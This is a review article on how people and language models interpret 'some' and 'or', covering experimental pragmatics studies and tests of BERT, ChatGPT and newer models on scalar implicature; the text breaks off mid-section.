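# How language models read "some" and "or": scalar implicature and quantifier strengthening

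## What strengthening "some" and "or" means, and how people do it

A scalar implicature is an inference from the use of a weaker word to the denial of a stronger one. Someone who hears "some of the students passed" usually concludes that not all of them did, and someone who hears "Ann or Ben passed" often concludes that they did not both pass. Neither conclusion follows logically from the words. Hearers draw these conclusions because the speaker could have used a stronger word ("all" or "and") but did not. Scalar implicature is part of pragmatics, the study of what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their sentences. Psychologists have run experiments on it with children and adults for more than two decades, and researchers have since tested language models on similar sentences. Judging a model's answers requires knowing how reliably people make the inference.

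### From "some" to "not all"

The standard explanation goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that hearers work out what speakers mean by assuming that they cooperate. Take a class of four students whose teacher says, "Some of the students passed." The reasoning, in the form that Kissine and De Brabanter (2023), in *Pragmatic responses to under-informative some-statements are not scalar implicatures*, give it, runs like this:

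1. Literally, the sentence means that at least one of the students passed, possibly all.
2. The teacher could have said "All of the students passed". That statement is stronger: whenever it is true the "some" sentence is true as well, but not the reverse.
3. Cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation needs and assert only what they have evidence for. A teacher who believed that all four had passed would have said so.
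4. The teacher knows the results.
5. So the teacher believes that not all of the students passed, and conveys this by choosing "some".

Step 4 is easy to overlook. If the teacher has marked only half the papers, the hearer can conclude only that the teacher does not believe that all passed, which is much weaker than concluding that not all passed.

The linguist Laurence Horn added an account of where the alternative in step 2 comes from. On his view words form scales ordered by informativeness, such as some/all, or/and and possible/certain, and the use of a lower word brings the higher one into play. (People draw the inference far more readily for some scales than for others.)

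Write S for "is a student" and P for "passed". The two readings are then

- literal: ∃x (Sx ∧ Px)
- strengthened: ∃x (Sx ∧ Px) ∧ ¬∀x (Sx → Px)

Each of the four students either passed or failed, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible results. The literal reading is false only if nobody passed, so it is true in 15 of them. The strengthened reading is also false if everybody passed, which leaves 14. Noveck and Sperber (2007), in *The why and how of experimental pragmatics*, take "some of the" to require at least two, which lowers the counts to 11 and 10. Either way, the two readings differ only when all four passed, and most of the experiments below put people in that situation.

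"Or" works the same way, with "Ann and Ben passed" as the stronger statement that the speaker avoided:

- literal: A ∨ B
- strengthened: (A ∨ B) ∧ ¬(A ∧ B)

The literal reading of "or" is true in three of the four combinations of results for Ann and Ben, and the strengthened reading is true in two. When the other two students can each pass or fail, those become 12 and 8 of the 16 possible results, so strengthening "or" rules out a third of what the literal reading allows. A sentence like "Jane is in Paris or in Madrid" is a poor test of strengthening, because a person cannot be in two cities at once and hearers can exclude both without an implicature. Noveck and Sperber doubt that hearers usually exclude both in sentences like "She wears sunglasses or a cap", but they give no counts.

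A question about such sentences can have two correct answers, depending on the standard used. Suppose a parent hears the teacher's remark and wonders whether anyone failed. Under logical entailment, a conclusion follows only if it is true in every situation where the premise is true, so "someone failed" does not follow, since all four may have passed. If the standard is what the speaker meant, the parent is right to expect at least one failure, unless the context suggests otherwise. Calling an answer a mistake makes sense only after the tester has said which standard applies.

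### Where the inference disappears

Speakers can take the inference back without contradicting themselves, as in "Some of the students passed; in fact, all of them did." Linguists call this cancellation, and it is the usual test for telling an implicature from an entailment. "Some of the students passed; in fact, none of them did" is a contradiction, because the second half denies the literal meaning of the first. Grodner, Klein and colleagues (2010), in *"Some," and possibly all, scalar inferences are not delayed*, illustrate cancellation with a girl who has some of the balloons and, in fact, all of them.

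Context can have the same effect without anyone saying "in fact". Noveck and Sperber imagine a couple, Jane and Henry, who have agreed that Henry will fetch the dessert as soon as their dinner guests begin to arrive. The bell rings and Jane shouts, "Some of the guests have arrived." Henry leaves for the shop. He doesn't consider whether all the guests have arrived, because Jane's sentence answers the question of whether he should go now. If he had asked whether everyone was there, he would have taken the same words to mean no. The question under discussion is the question that an utterance is taken to answer, whether or not anyone has asked it aloud.

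Grice distinguished generalized implicatures, which a form of words normally carries, from particularized ones, which depend on the occasion. Degen (2015), in *Investigating the distribution of some (but not all) implicatures*, illustrates the difference with Dan's reply to a question from Masha, "Some of the students failed." If Masha asked whether the exam was hard, Dan also implies that it was. If she asked whether the teacher did a good job, he implies that the teacher did not. These two implicatures are particularized, and each disappears when the question changes. The implicature that not all of the students failed seems to arise with either question, which is why linguists long treated it as the model case of a generalized implicature.

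Grammar also affects whether readers strengthen "some". If all four students passed, readers ordinarily take the promise "If some of the students passed, the school keeps its funding" to apply, although a strengthened "some" would exclude this case. Step 2 of the derivation explains why. Inside an if-clause, "all" makes the whole sentence weaker. "If all of the students passed, the school keeps its funding" guarantees the funding in only one of the 16 results, while the version with "some" guarantees it in 15. A speaker who chose "some" has already made the stronger statement, so there is no stronger one left to deny.

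Negation has the same effect on "or". "Ann did not pass algebra or geometry" means ¬(A ∨ G), that she failed both. If "or" excluded "both" here, the sentence would also be true if Ann had passed both subjects, which hardly anyone would mean. The alternative with "and" is again weaker, since ¬(A ∧ G) requires only one failure. Linguists call if-clauses and the scope of negation downward-entailing environments, where a stronger word makes the whole sentence weaker. The inference can also reverse direction in these environments. "Not all of the students passed" normally conveys that some did, because "none" would have been the stronger statement.

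### How often people draw it

*When children are more logical than adults* (Noveck, 2001) reports the experiment that set off most of the later work. Noveck asked French-speaking adults and children aged eight and ten whether they agreed with statements such as "Some giraffes have long necks", using the French word *certains* for "some". Researchers call such a sentence underinformative because it is literally true, but "all" would be true as well. Agreement fits the literal reading, while rejection usually indicates the strengthened one. According to Noveck and Sperber, children accepted these sentences about 87 percent of the time, and adults 41 percent. The student who ran the sessions did not know which items mattered and supposed they were absurd fillers like "Some crows have radios". Both age groups answered the 25 control items as expected, so the children's acceptance does not seem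 to come from confusion about the task.

So children kept closer to the logical meanings than adults did, but they can also strengthen "some". Guasti, Chierchia and colleagues (2005), in *Why children and adults sometimes (but not always) compute implicatures*, found that seven-year-olds accepted the giraffe type of sentence 88 percent of the time and adults 50 percent. After the children were trained to choose the most specific description of a scene, their rate fell to 52 percent, but the effect was gone a week later. The researchers also told stories in which the characters debated how to travel and all chose to ride a horse. When the story made "all" clearly relevant in this way, the children's answers to "some" resembled those of adults.

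A little training can change adults' answers too. In another experiment, Noveck showed people two open boxes, one holding a parrot and the other a parrot and a bear, and told them that a covered box matched one of the two. The covered box therefore had to contain a parrot, but a puppet said only that it might. About 35 percent of adults agreed with the puppet. In a second version, participants first spent a few minutes answering pointed practice questions about a similar set of boxes, and 75 percent of adults agreed. These experiments tested "might" rather than "some", but the structure is the same.

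Adults split roughly evenly on the giraffe sentence, so "as humans do" is an awkward target for a model. A model that always rejects the sentence differs from the overall human results about as much as one that always accepts it, even though each matches many individual people.

Sentences about giraffes' necks are also strange things to say, so Degen studied "some" in ordinary conversation. She took the uses of "some" from part of the Switchboard corpus of recorded telephone conversations between American strangers. She dropped those where the grammar made a "not all" reading very unlikely ("some list") or where "some" stood alone, which left 1,363. On each trial, one of 243 raters recruited online read the utterance with up to ten preceding utterances, next to a copy with "but not all" inserted after "some", and rated how similar the two were in meaning from 1 to 7. A high rating indicates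 that the original utterance already conveyed "not all". Most items received ten ratings.

Degen found a mean rating of 3.9, with 44.7 percent of ratings above the midpoint and 46.6 percent below it. If people drew the inference from "some" by default, the ratings should have clustered near the top. "I like some country music" averaged 6.9 and "That would take some planning" averaged 1.4. Much of this variation was predictable. Utterances with "some of" averaged 5 and those without "of" averaged 3.5, because "some of" refers to a group already in the conversation, which the hearer can divide into members the statement applies to and members it doesn't. Even among the "some of" cases, 23 percent of ratings were below the midpoint.

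Degen discusses weaknesses in the measure. "Some, but not all, planning" is barely English, and a rater may have marked it down for that alone. Raters may also spread their answers over any scale they are given. But if they had used the scale at random, nearly every item's average would have been close to 4, whereas the actual averages covered almost the whole scale. The data include little evidence about if-clauses and negation. In a random sample of 50 utterances, Degen found only two outside the ordinary kind of environment. Both were yes-or-no questions, and both scored above the overall mean. "Usually disappears" is therefore the right strength for the claim about grammar, at least until someone tests those positions on natural speech.

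### Does it take effort?

Psychologists have debated how hearers get from "some" to "not all". The linguist Stephen Levinson proposed in 2000 that hearers infer "not all" by default when they meet "some", and withdraw the inference when the context requires. He reasoned that because people articulate speech slowly, automatic inferences that take little effort would let speakers leave much unsaid. Relevance theory, which Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson developed, holds that hearers narrow the meaning of "some" only when that helps to make the utterance worth hearing in its context, and that the narrowing takes effort.

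Noveck and Sperber question the economy argument with a calculation. Let *d* be the effort of drawing the inference automatically, *c* the effort of withdrawing it, *p* the effort of working it out from context, and *f* the share of uses in which it has to be withdrawn. On average, the default takes *d* + *fc* per use, and the contextual route takes (1 − *f*)*p*. The default saves effort only if *d* + *fc* is smaller than (1 − *f*)*p*, which becomes less likely as *f* grows. They suggest that the default might already stop saving effort when *f* is a third. Degen's ratings suggest that *f* for "some" is not small, though a low similarity rating is not quite the same as a withdrawn inference.

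The accounts make opposite predictions about speed. On Levinson's, the literal reading should be slower, because the hearer has to draw the inference and then undo it. On relevance theory the strengthened reading should be slower, provided that nothing in the context has already suggested it. Bott and Noveck (2004), in *Some utterances are underinformative*, tested this with category sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals", mixed with controls such as "All elephants are insects". Noveck and Sperber report these results for the underinformative sentences:

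| Experiment | Task | Literal reading | Strengthened reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow an instruction on how to take "some"; judge true or false | about 90% correct, 0.8 s | about 60% correct, 1.4 s |
| 2 | Same instructions; agree or disagree with "Mary says the following sentence is false" | about 90% correct, around 4 s | about 70% correct, nearly 6 s |
| 3 | No instruction; judge true or false | about 40% of answers, 2.7 s | about 60% of answers, 3.3 s |
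| 4, short limit | Judge within 0.9 s | 72% of answers | 28% of answers |
| 4, long limit | Judge within 3 s | 56% of answers | 44% of answers |

The second experiment tested whether people were simply slower to press "false", the key for the strengthened reading in the first experiment. Mary's remark reversed the keys, so the strengthened reading now meant pressing "agree", but it was still slower. In the fourth experiment, the words appeared at the same pace under both time limits, and only the time for answering differed. With the longer limit, accuracy on the control sentences rose by about five points and literal answers to "some" became less common, so time pressure did more than make people careless.

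A 2006 study by Richard Breheny and colleagues measured how long people took to read the phrase "the class notes or the summary". People read it more slowly in a story that favoured "one or the other" than in a story that favoured "either or both", which also counts against the idea that they strengthen "or" by default. Noveck and Sperber are partisans here, since Sperber co-founded the theory that these results favour and Noveck ran many of the experiments, but they concede that other theories could make the same prediction.

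Grodner and colleagues argue that the delays need not mean the inference is slow. To call "Some elephants are mammals" true, a person needs to find an elephant that is a mammal. To call it false on the strengthened reading, the person must also look for elephants that are not mammals and find none. The extra time could go into that search, even if the inference itself is instantaneous. Reading times have a similar problem, since "some but not all" makes the reader keep track of a second group, the ones left out.

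Grodner's team preferred to track people's eye movements. In an earlier eye-tracking study, from 2009, Yi Ting Huang and Jesse Snedeker showed people a girl with only part of the set of socks (two) and a girl with the full set of soccer balls (three), and asked them to point to the girl with "some of the socks". A listener who inferred "not all" could have looked at the right girl before hearing the noun. Listeners took 1,000 to 1,200 milliseconds from the start of "some" to settle on her, compared with 200 to 400 for "all" or a number. In the version by Grodner's team, a recorded voice first announced the full sets ("four balls, four planets, and four balloons"), no instruction used a number, and the speaker ran "some of" together as "summa", so that the "of" was audible early. Participants then heard, for example, "Click on the girl who has summa the balls". One girl had two of the four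 balls and another had all four balloons. Because "balls" and "balloons" begin alike, the noun was ambiguous for a moment.

This time, 24 participants began to look more at the correct girl 200 to 300 milliseconds after the start of "summa", as they did for "alla" and "nunna". Speech takes at least about 200 milliseconds to affect eye movements. In a control display where two girls each had part of a set, so the inference could not identify the correct one, the preference became reliable only after 500 milliseconds.

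That result shows that "not all" can arise without a delay. It supports Levinson less than it might seem to, because the same researchers stress that when an inference arises is a separate question from whether it depends on context. The result is even compatible with relevance theory, which predicts a delay only where the context has not prepared the strengthened reading. Here a voice counted out the full sets beforehand, which is considerable preparation. Huang and Snedeker (2018) still defend a delay in *Some inferences still take time*. It seems safe to say that people can be fast when the context makes the contrast with "all" obvious, and that the strengthened answer takes longer with isolated category sentences, whatever the reason.

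### What a rejected sentence shows

Much of this evidence faces a more basic objection. Hearers of the giraffe sentence can't derive "not all" in the way Grice described, because they know that all giraffes have long necks and have no reason to conclude that the speaker believes otherwise. Kissine and De Brabanter propose that people reach the answer "false" by a shorter inference that doesn't involve the thought "some but not all". People recognize that nobody would normally say "some" here, conclude that the sentence is wrong for the situation, and therefore judge it false.

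They tested the idea in three studies, each with about a hundred participants, of whom 79 to 94 remained after exclusions. People saw twelve balls, green for a successful shot and red for a miss, with the sentence "The player scored with some balls". In the critical trials, all twelve were green. Around 30 percent of the judgments in these trials were "false" in the first two studies. The third study asked whether the sentence was the right thing to say, and about 40 percent of the answers were "no". Participants then chose between two paraphrases, "some, maybe all the balls" and "some, but not all the balls". If people rejected the sentence because of the strengthened reading, they should have picked the second paraphrase. The estimated probability that they did was under 1 percent in the first two studies and around 30 percent in the third. The same people mostly picked "some, but not all"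 when only five of the balls were green, so they had no fixed preference for the literal paraphrase.

The finding is striking but perhaps not decisive. In the second study the picture stayed on the screen while participants completed the sentence "You decided that the sentence above is FALSE because it means that ...". With twelve green balls in view, "some, maybe all" is no reason to answer "false", but it is the only paraphrase that is true of the picture, and people may have chosen it for that. Kissine and De Brabanter themselves think that participants in the first study picked whatever best matched the situation, and they allow that the inference might occur below awareness. Their point still limits what a tester can conclude when a person or a model answers "false". The answer shows sensitivity to an odd use of "some", but the tester needs a separate question to establish whether "not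 all" was part of the interpretation.

How often people strengthen "some" also depends heavily on the question they are asked. In the studies that Kissine and De Brabanter survey, people call an underinformative "some" sentence false in 30 to 40 percent of answers, but call it inappropriate in 80 to 98 percent when asked about appropriateness. In 2009, Bart Geurts and Nausicaa Pouscoulous asked the same participants both an inference question and a truth question about the sentence "Some of the Bs are in the box on the left." When asked whether it implied that some of the Bs were not in that box, 62 percent said yes, but 34 percent called the sentence false when shown a box that held all the Bs.

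## The IMPPRES test of 2020: models trained on sentence inference

In the task of natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It answers "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. Given the premise "Ann and Ben passed", the hypothesis "Ann passed" is an entailment, "Nobody passed" is a contradiction, and "Ann studied hard" is neutral.

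The label "entailment" usually has a looser meaning in sentence-inference data than in logic. Ido Dagan and colleagues proposed in 2006 that a premise entails a hypothesis if a person who reads the premise would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true, and later datasets adopted similar definitions. By that definition, "Some students passed" may well entail "Not all students passed", although in logic it does not. Either answer is therefore defensible for a model trained on such data. In *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) built a test to find out which answer the models of the time gave.

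### Items and labels

IMPPRES has about 25,500 sentence pairs. Roughly a third test scalar implicatures, and the rest test presuppositions, which are things a speaker takes for granted. Someone who says "Jo's cat yawned," for example, takes for granted that Jo has a cat. A program wrote the sentences by filling templates with words from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items, each annotated with the grammatical features needed to form correct sentences. The results are mostly grammatical but often bizarre, like "These mushrooms or these restaurants have stunned Tina."

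Each implicature item consists of four sentences. Here is a "some" item built on an example from the paper, next to an "or" item from the copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and data:

| | "Some" item | "Or" item |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker word | Some skateboards tipped over. | Those windows or these closets have shut. |
| Stronger word | All skateboards tipped over. | Those windows and these closets have shut. |
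| Stronger word denied | Not all skateboards tipped over. | Those windows and these closets haven't both shut. |
| Weaker word denied | No skateboards tipped over. | Neither those windows nor these closets have shut. |

Any of the four can be the premise and any of the other three the hypothesis, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. Each pair has two correct labels, one for a reader who keeps to the literal meaning and one for a reader who strengthens:

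| "Some" item | "Or" item | Logical label | Pragmatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| some → not all | or → not both | neutral | entailment |
| not all → some | not both → or | neutral | entailment |
| some → all | or → and | neutral | contradiction |
| all → some | and → or | entailment | contradiction |
| not all → none | not both → neither | neutral | contradiction |
| none → not all | neither → not both | entailment | contradiction |
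| all ↔ none | and ↔ neither | contradiction | contradiction |
| some ↔ none | or ↔ neither | contradiction | contradiction |
| all ↔ not all | and ↔ not both | contradiction | contradiction |

The first six rows are the target pairs, where the two labels always differ. Each of the last three rows covers two control pairs, one for each order of the sentences.

The first and third rows show the familiar inference from "some" to "not all". The second row shows the reverse, from "not all" to "some".

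The hypothesis that some skateboards tipped over follows logically from the premise that all of them did, provided there are any skateboards. The sequence still sounds odd, because nobody who had just learned that all of them tipped over would go on to say that some did. The pragmatic label is "contradiction" because "some" is read as "some but not all", which conflicts with the premise. The giraffe sentence creates the same conflict, but with something people already know about giraffes instead of a stated premise. Adults split roughly evenly on that sentence, so "contradiction" is a strict label for what a pragmatic reader would say. "No skateboards tipped over" followed by "Not all skateboards tipped over" has the same structure at the negative end of the scale.

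The "or" item works the same way. If the windows or the closets have shut, it is logically possible that both have, but the strengthened reading rules that out. If both have shut, the "or" sentence is literally true but false once strengthened. If they haven't both shut, neither may have, though a speaker who knew that neither had would normally have said "neither".

### What the models did

Jeretič and colleagues tested three models, all trained on MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs from several genres of speech and writing. The simplest was a bag-of-words model, which adds up numerical representations of the words in each sentence and ignores their order. InferSent reads the words in sequence with a recurrent network. BERT, a language model from Google, had learned to fill in missing words in a large body of text before the researchers trained it on MultiNLI. On ordinary MultiNLI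 pairs, the bag-of-words model was right 49.6 percent of the time, InferSent 67.6 percent and BERT 86.6 percent.

Only BERT passed the controls, with near-perfect scores for every type of word. The other two did so unevenly that their answers to the target pairs reveal little about "some" or "or". BERT's own results differed sharply between words:

| Words | Example (premise → hypothesis) | BERT on the target pairs |
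|---|---|---|
| some / all | Some skateboards tipped over. → Not all skateboards tipped over. | 55% pragmatic, 36% logical, 9% neither |
| or / and | These cats or those fish appear. → These cats and those fish don't both appear. | Treated the two words as synonyms |
| Adjectives (good / excellent) | Banks are fine. → Banks are not great. | Treated the two words as synonyms |
| Verbs (run / sprint) | Dawn went towards the hills. → Dawn did not get to the hills. | Treated the two words as synonyms |
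| Modals (can / have to) | Jerry could wake up. → Jerry didn't need to wake up. | Answers split among all three labels |
| Numerals (2 / 3, 10 / 100) | Ten bananas were scorching. → One hundred bananas weren't scorching. | No consistent reading |

BERT labelled sentences with "or" as entailing the same sentences with "and", as if "those windows or these closets have shut" guaranteed that both had. That is wrong on both the literal and the strengthened reading. It also labelled "and" as entailing "or", which matches the logical label, but a model that confuses the two words would give the same answer. The same thing happened with "good" and "excellent". A model can't infer "not excellent" from "good" unless it treats "excellent" as stronger, so these results don't show whether BERT reads "or" literally or pragmatically.

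The control pairs had not revealed the problem because each combines a negative sentence with a positive one, and the right answer is always "contradiction". A model could pass all six by answering "contradiction" whenever only one of the two sentences contained a negative word, even if it did not distinguish "or" from "and".

That shortcut can't explain the "some" results. The two pairings of "some" with "not all" also combine a positive sentence with a negative one, but the answer "contradiction" fits neither reading of "some". Only 9 percent of BERT's answers across the six target pairings fitted neither reading, so at most 27 percent of its answers to those two pairings can have been "contradiction".

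Jeretič and colleagues write in their abstract that BERT "reliably" treats the implicature of "some" as an entailment. The 55 percent average is weaker than "reliably" suggests, but it covers all six target pairings, and BERT's answers varied among them. BERT gave the pragmatic label more often when the word to be strengthened was in the premise, as in "some" followed by "all", than when the order was reversed. Negation lowered the rate, so "some" followed by "not all" received the label less often than "some" followed by "all", though still more often than "not all" followed by "some".

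### An inference or a habit?

BERT had few chances to learn this from MultiNLI. The researchers drew 200 random pairs from the part of the collection used for checking models and gave them to three annotators with a combined 17 years of training in formal semantics and pragmatics. At least two annotators agreed on an implicature in only three pairs, and all three were loose inferences from world knowledge rather than implicatures triggered by a word like "some".

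Jeretič and colleagues therefore credit BERT's earlier training on ordinary text. People write expecting readers to draw inferences, and a model that learns to predict their words may pick up the resulting patterns. MultiNLI would then have taught BERT only that such inferences count as entailments. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, for instance by training the same network without the earlier stage. The audit also leaves some room for doubt, because finding no case in 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5 percent, which could still mean thousands of examples in a training set of several hundred thousand pairs.

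A model can also learn to associate a word with a label, and the researchers suspect that this happened elsewhere in their test. BERT almost never accepted that "Both flowers that bloomed died" entails "There are exactly two flowers that bloomed". They suggest that the annotators who wrote MultiNLI may have used "exactly" disproportionately in neutral hypotheses. A similar association could explain why BERT looked especially pragmatic when "some" was followed by "all". If the annotators also tended to write false hypotheses by using "all", BERT would answer "contradiction" to that pair without reasoning about what a speaker could have said.

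BERT might also have stored "some but not all" as the meaning of "some". A model that did this and read all other words literally would give the pragmatic label to three of the six target pairings ("some → not all", "some → all" and "all → some") and the logical label to the other three. Its score would be 50 percent pragmatic and 50 percent logical, not far from BERT's 55 and 36. It would also seem less pragmatic around negation, as BERT did. The match is imperfect, though, because such a model would give the pragmatic label equally often to "some → all" and "all → some", whereas BERT gave it more often to "some → all".

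Cancellation would help distinguish a stored meaning from an inference, but none of the twelve pairings includes a continuation such as "in fact, all of them did", an if-clause, or a speaker who has seen only part of the evidence. The pairings also lack any conversation in which the sentence might be a reply. BERT often treated "some" and "all" as incompatible, but its answers don't establish why.

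The labels are also limited because they come from linguistic theory, not from people's judgments of these sentences. Later researchers have still used the items. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models the items with "some", "or" and modals, and asked what the speaker believes instead of asking for one of the three labels.

### Predicting how strongly people infer "not all"

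In a second study presented at the same conference in 2020, *Harnessing the linguistic signal to predict scalar inferences*, Schuster, Chen and Degen (2019) trained a network to predict the average rating that Degen's participants had given each telephone sentence for how well "some" matched "some, but not all". The network passed BERT's representations of the words through a recurrent network and combined the results into a single score, giving some words more weight than others. The researchers trained it on 954 sentences and tested it on the remaining 408.

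On those 408, the predictions correlated with the human averages at r = 0.78. The researchers also repeatedly resampled the human ratings, and the new averages correlated with the old at about 0.93, which is a rough ceiling for any model. The network's main fault was that it seldom predicted an average below 2 or above 6, although people's averages went further in both directions.

A network of this size might reach 0.78 through accidental regularities in the data. To check, the researchers wrote 25 new sentences about such things as organic farmers milking goats, and made 32 versions of each. The versions differed in whether "some" belonged to the subject or the object, whether "of the" followed it, and whether the noun had modifiers before or after it. The network predicted a stronger inference

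- with "some of the farmers" than with "some farmers";
- when the phrase with "some" was the subject of the sentence;
- when the noun had no modifier ("farmers" rather than "organic farmers in the mountains").

Degen had found the same three effects in people's ratings. The network reproduced them on tidy written sentences, although it had learned only from transcripts full of hesitations and repetitions. The researchers also added the network's predictions to a statistical model that explained people's ratings from hand-coded features of the sentences. The predictions then explained most of what "of", subject position and modification had explained before, so the network had evidently learned something close to those features.

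The network could not use the conversation. Giving it the preceding utterances, which Degen's participants had also seen, did not improve its predictions and sometimes made them worse. To check whether people had ignored the context too, Schuster and colleagues recruited 680 new participants to rate the sentences without it. The new averages correlated with the old ones at only 0.68, so the original participants had used the context. The new averages also lay closer to the middle of the scale, which suggests that people were often unsure without the conversation.

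This network's success shows that much of the variation in people's readings can be predicted from the sentence alone. But the network learned from hundreds of human answers, so its success isn't evidence that a language model would strengthen "some" without such training.

The same approach worked less well for "or". In *Predicting scalar inferences from "or" to "not both" using neural sentence encoders*, Li, Schuster and Degen had people rate 1,244 sentences from telephone conversations by comparing each with a copy that ended in "but not both". "You're either liberal or conservative" averaged 6.56 out of 7, and "I don't believe in drugs or alcohol" averaged 1.11. The network learned that "either" strengthens the inference and that negation weakens it, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.466 with people's ratings. Raters often disagreed about the same sentence, and Li and colleagues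 think this was partly because "but not both" sounds odd after many ordinary uses of "or". They take this oddness as a sign that a speaker who says "or" is not always choosing it over "and".

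## Do models adjust the reading to the question and to what the speaker knows?

People strengthen "some" and "or" less often when someone asks for the literal truth, when the difference between "some" and "all" doesn't matter to the conversation, and when the speaker hasn't checked every case. A system that had only stored "some but not all" as the meaning of "some" would have no basis for changing its answer. Testing for these adjustments can therefore show whether a model reasons about the speaker or applies a fixed reading to the word, a question that BERT's answers to the IMPPRES pairs left open.

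### Asking for the literal truth

In early 2023, a team of linguists repeated three human experiments with the 13 February version of ChatGPT, preregistering the design and analysis of each. The first came from a 2012 study by Ryan Doran and colleagues. In one item, Irene asks how much cake Gus ate at his sister's birthday party, and Sam replies that Gus ate most of it. The item then states as fact that Gus ate the entire cake. Sam's reply is literally true, but "most" normally conveys "not all", so "false" counts as the strengthened answer. The team asked ChatGPT whether what Sam said was "true or false" in 200 runs, and whether it was "literally true or false" in another 200.

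People in Doran's study answered "false" 50 percent of the time with the ordinary wording and 44 percent when the instructions asked for the literal meaning. ChatGPT answered "false" 81 and 78 percent of the time, respectively. The team concluded that ChatGPT could not suppress implicatures even on request, but the numbers are too imprecise to support that. On the log-odds scale of their statistical model, the human drop is about −0.24. The estimate for ChatGPT was −0.15, with a 95 percent interval from −0.9 to 0.63, so an adjustment as large as the human one is well within the range. The clear difference is that ChatGPT answered "false" much more often under both instructions. These rates aren't specific to "some", because the 44 test items covered many kinds of implicature, such as the inference that the window is in the bathroom from "She walked into the bathroom. The window was open."

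Doran's team had also asked people to answer on behalf of "Literal Lucy", a character who takes everything literally. That instruction is harder to miss than the single word "literally". The linguists planned to try it only if ChatGPT passed a preliminary check, which it consistently failed.

Kou and colleagues also varied the question, using newer models and category sentences like "Some elephants are mammals". In the human studies they cite, between 54 and 100 percent of adults rejected such sentences, depending on the task. Qwen3 is a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the versions with 4 to 32 billion parameters accepted nearly all the sentences. They did so whether they were asked if the sentence was true, if it was a good way to describe the facts, or where it belonged on a scale from "completely right" to "completely wrong". On that scale, Qwen3-8B found fault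 with 2.5 percent of the sentences when it answered without first writing out its reasoning. Only Qwen3-14B's answers changed with the question, when it was asked about a good description. Unlike ChatGPT, which seemed to strengthen "some" regardless of the question, these models seemed unable to strengthen it.

Kou's team also asked models two questions about sentences such as "Some teenagers criticize Guy." One was whether the speaker believes that not all teenagers do. The other was about entailment, whether "Not all teenagers criticize Guy" must be true if the first sentence is. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the strengthened answer to the entailment question in only 0 to 9 percent of cases. On the belief question, their rates varied by 11 to 19 points with the amount of thinking, so each must have reached at least 11 percent in one setting. These models therefore drew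 some distinction between what the sentence entails and what the speaker believes, although the figures don't establish a large one. Qwen3-32B gave the strengthened answer to the entailment question more often, for at least 38 percent of the "some" items when it answered without thinking.

### When "all" or "both" is beside the point

The second ChatGPT experiment used six pairs of stories from a 2010 study by Arjen Zondervan. In one pair, Julie finds a crab on the beach and later a starfish, while Karin finds nothing. Their mother asks what kind of animals Julie found in one version, and who found a crab or a starfish in the other. Karin answers both questions by saying that Julie found a crab or a starfish. The reader judges whether the answer is true or false.

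If the mother wants to know what Julie found, it matters whether Julie found both. If she wants to know who found something, the useful part of the answer is Julie's name, and "a crab or a starfish" repeats the question. Zondervan's participants, who read the stories in Dutch, rejected the answer more often after the "what" question.

The third experiment changed the speaker's motive for choosing "some", following a 2009 study by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues. In the scenario, you have written a poem for your poetry club, and five other members have discussed it in your absence. One of them tells you either that some people loved it or that some people hated it, and the question is whether it's possible that everyone did. A speaker who knows that everyone loved the poem has good reason to say so, but one who knows that everyone hated it may say "some" to be kind. "Some people hated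 your poem" is therefore weaker evidence for "not all" than "some people loved your poem", and people treated it that way.

| What changed | Strengthened answers, people | Strengthened answers, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| "True or false" → "literally true or false" | 50% → 44% | 81% → 78% |
| "What did Julie find?" → "Who found a crab or a starfish?" | 67% → 41% | 1 of 600 → 2 of 600 |
| "Some people loved your poem" → "hated your poem" | 83% → 58% | 198 of 198 → 198 of 198 |

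ChatGPT read "or" literally in nearly every story and strengthened "some" every time. It judged about 96 percent of the filler items in the stories correctly, and the correct answer to half of those items was "false", so it was not answering "true" to everything.

The absence of any adjustment is more convincing here than in the cake experiment, but the experiments used few materials. Repeating a story hundreds of times shows how consistently one model answers it, but not whether other kinds of story would produce the same result. The answers were also single words, so the counts would hardly have changed if the "who" question had lowered ChatGPT's probability of answering "false" from 1 percent to 0.1 percent.

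Comparing "or" with "some" is riskier because the tasks differed. The beach stories called for a truth judgment, while the poem stories called for a judgment about what was possible given the speaker's remark. Geurts and Pouscoulous found that people strengthen "some" far more often when asked an inference question than when asked a truth question, so the type of question may also explain some of the difference between ChatGPT's readings of "or" and "some". The linguists suggested that ChatGPT strengthens so readily because it learned from text in which people mostly speak pragmatically, and because a machine has less need than a person to save effort. They admitted that this doesn't explain why ChatGPT reads "or" literally.

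### Similarity and surprise as evidence

Researchers can also look at a model's internal representations or probabilities instead of asking it questions. Cho and Kim (2024), in *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs*, did this with BERT and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that predicts text from left to right. They took 198 sentences whose subject began with "some" from the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts.

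Their first experiment had no context. They compared sentences like "Some information should be secret" with two others, "Not all information should be secret" and "Possibly all information should be secret". Each model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors *u* and *v*,

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

measures how similar they are. In BERT, the original was closer to the "not all" version for 170 of the 198 sentences. In GPT-2 it was closer for 145. Cho and Kim took this as a preference for the strengthened reading.

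The comparison uses a flawed paraphrase of the literal reading. "Some" literally means "at least one, possibly all", but the paraphrase leaves out "at least one" so that it is the same length as the other one. As a result, "Possibly all information should be secret" could be true even if none should be. The sentence is also odd, which may affect its vector. A control with "all" in place of "some" would help. If "All information should be secret" were also closer to the "not all" paraphrase than to the "possibly all" one, the result would have nothing to do with implicature.

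They rescaled each cosine to run from 0 to 1 and then applied the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns 0 into 0.5 and 1 into about 0.73. No pair of sentences could therefore score below 0.5, yet they describe the similarities as high because the scores lay between 0.5 and 1. The counts are unaffected, since neither step changes which similarity is larger.

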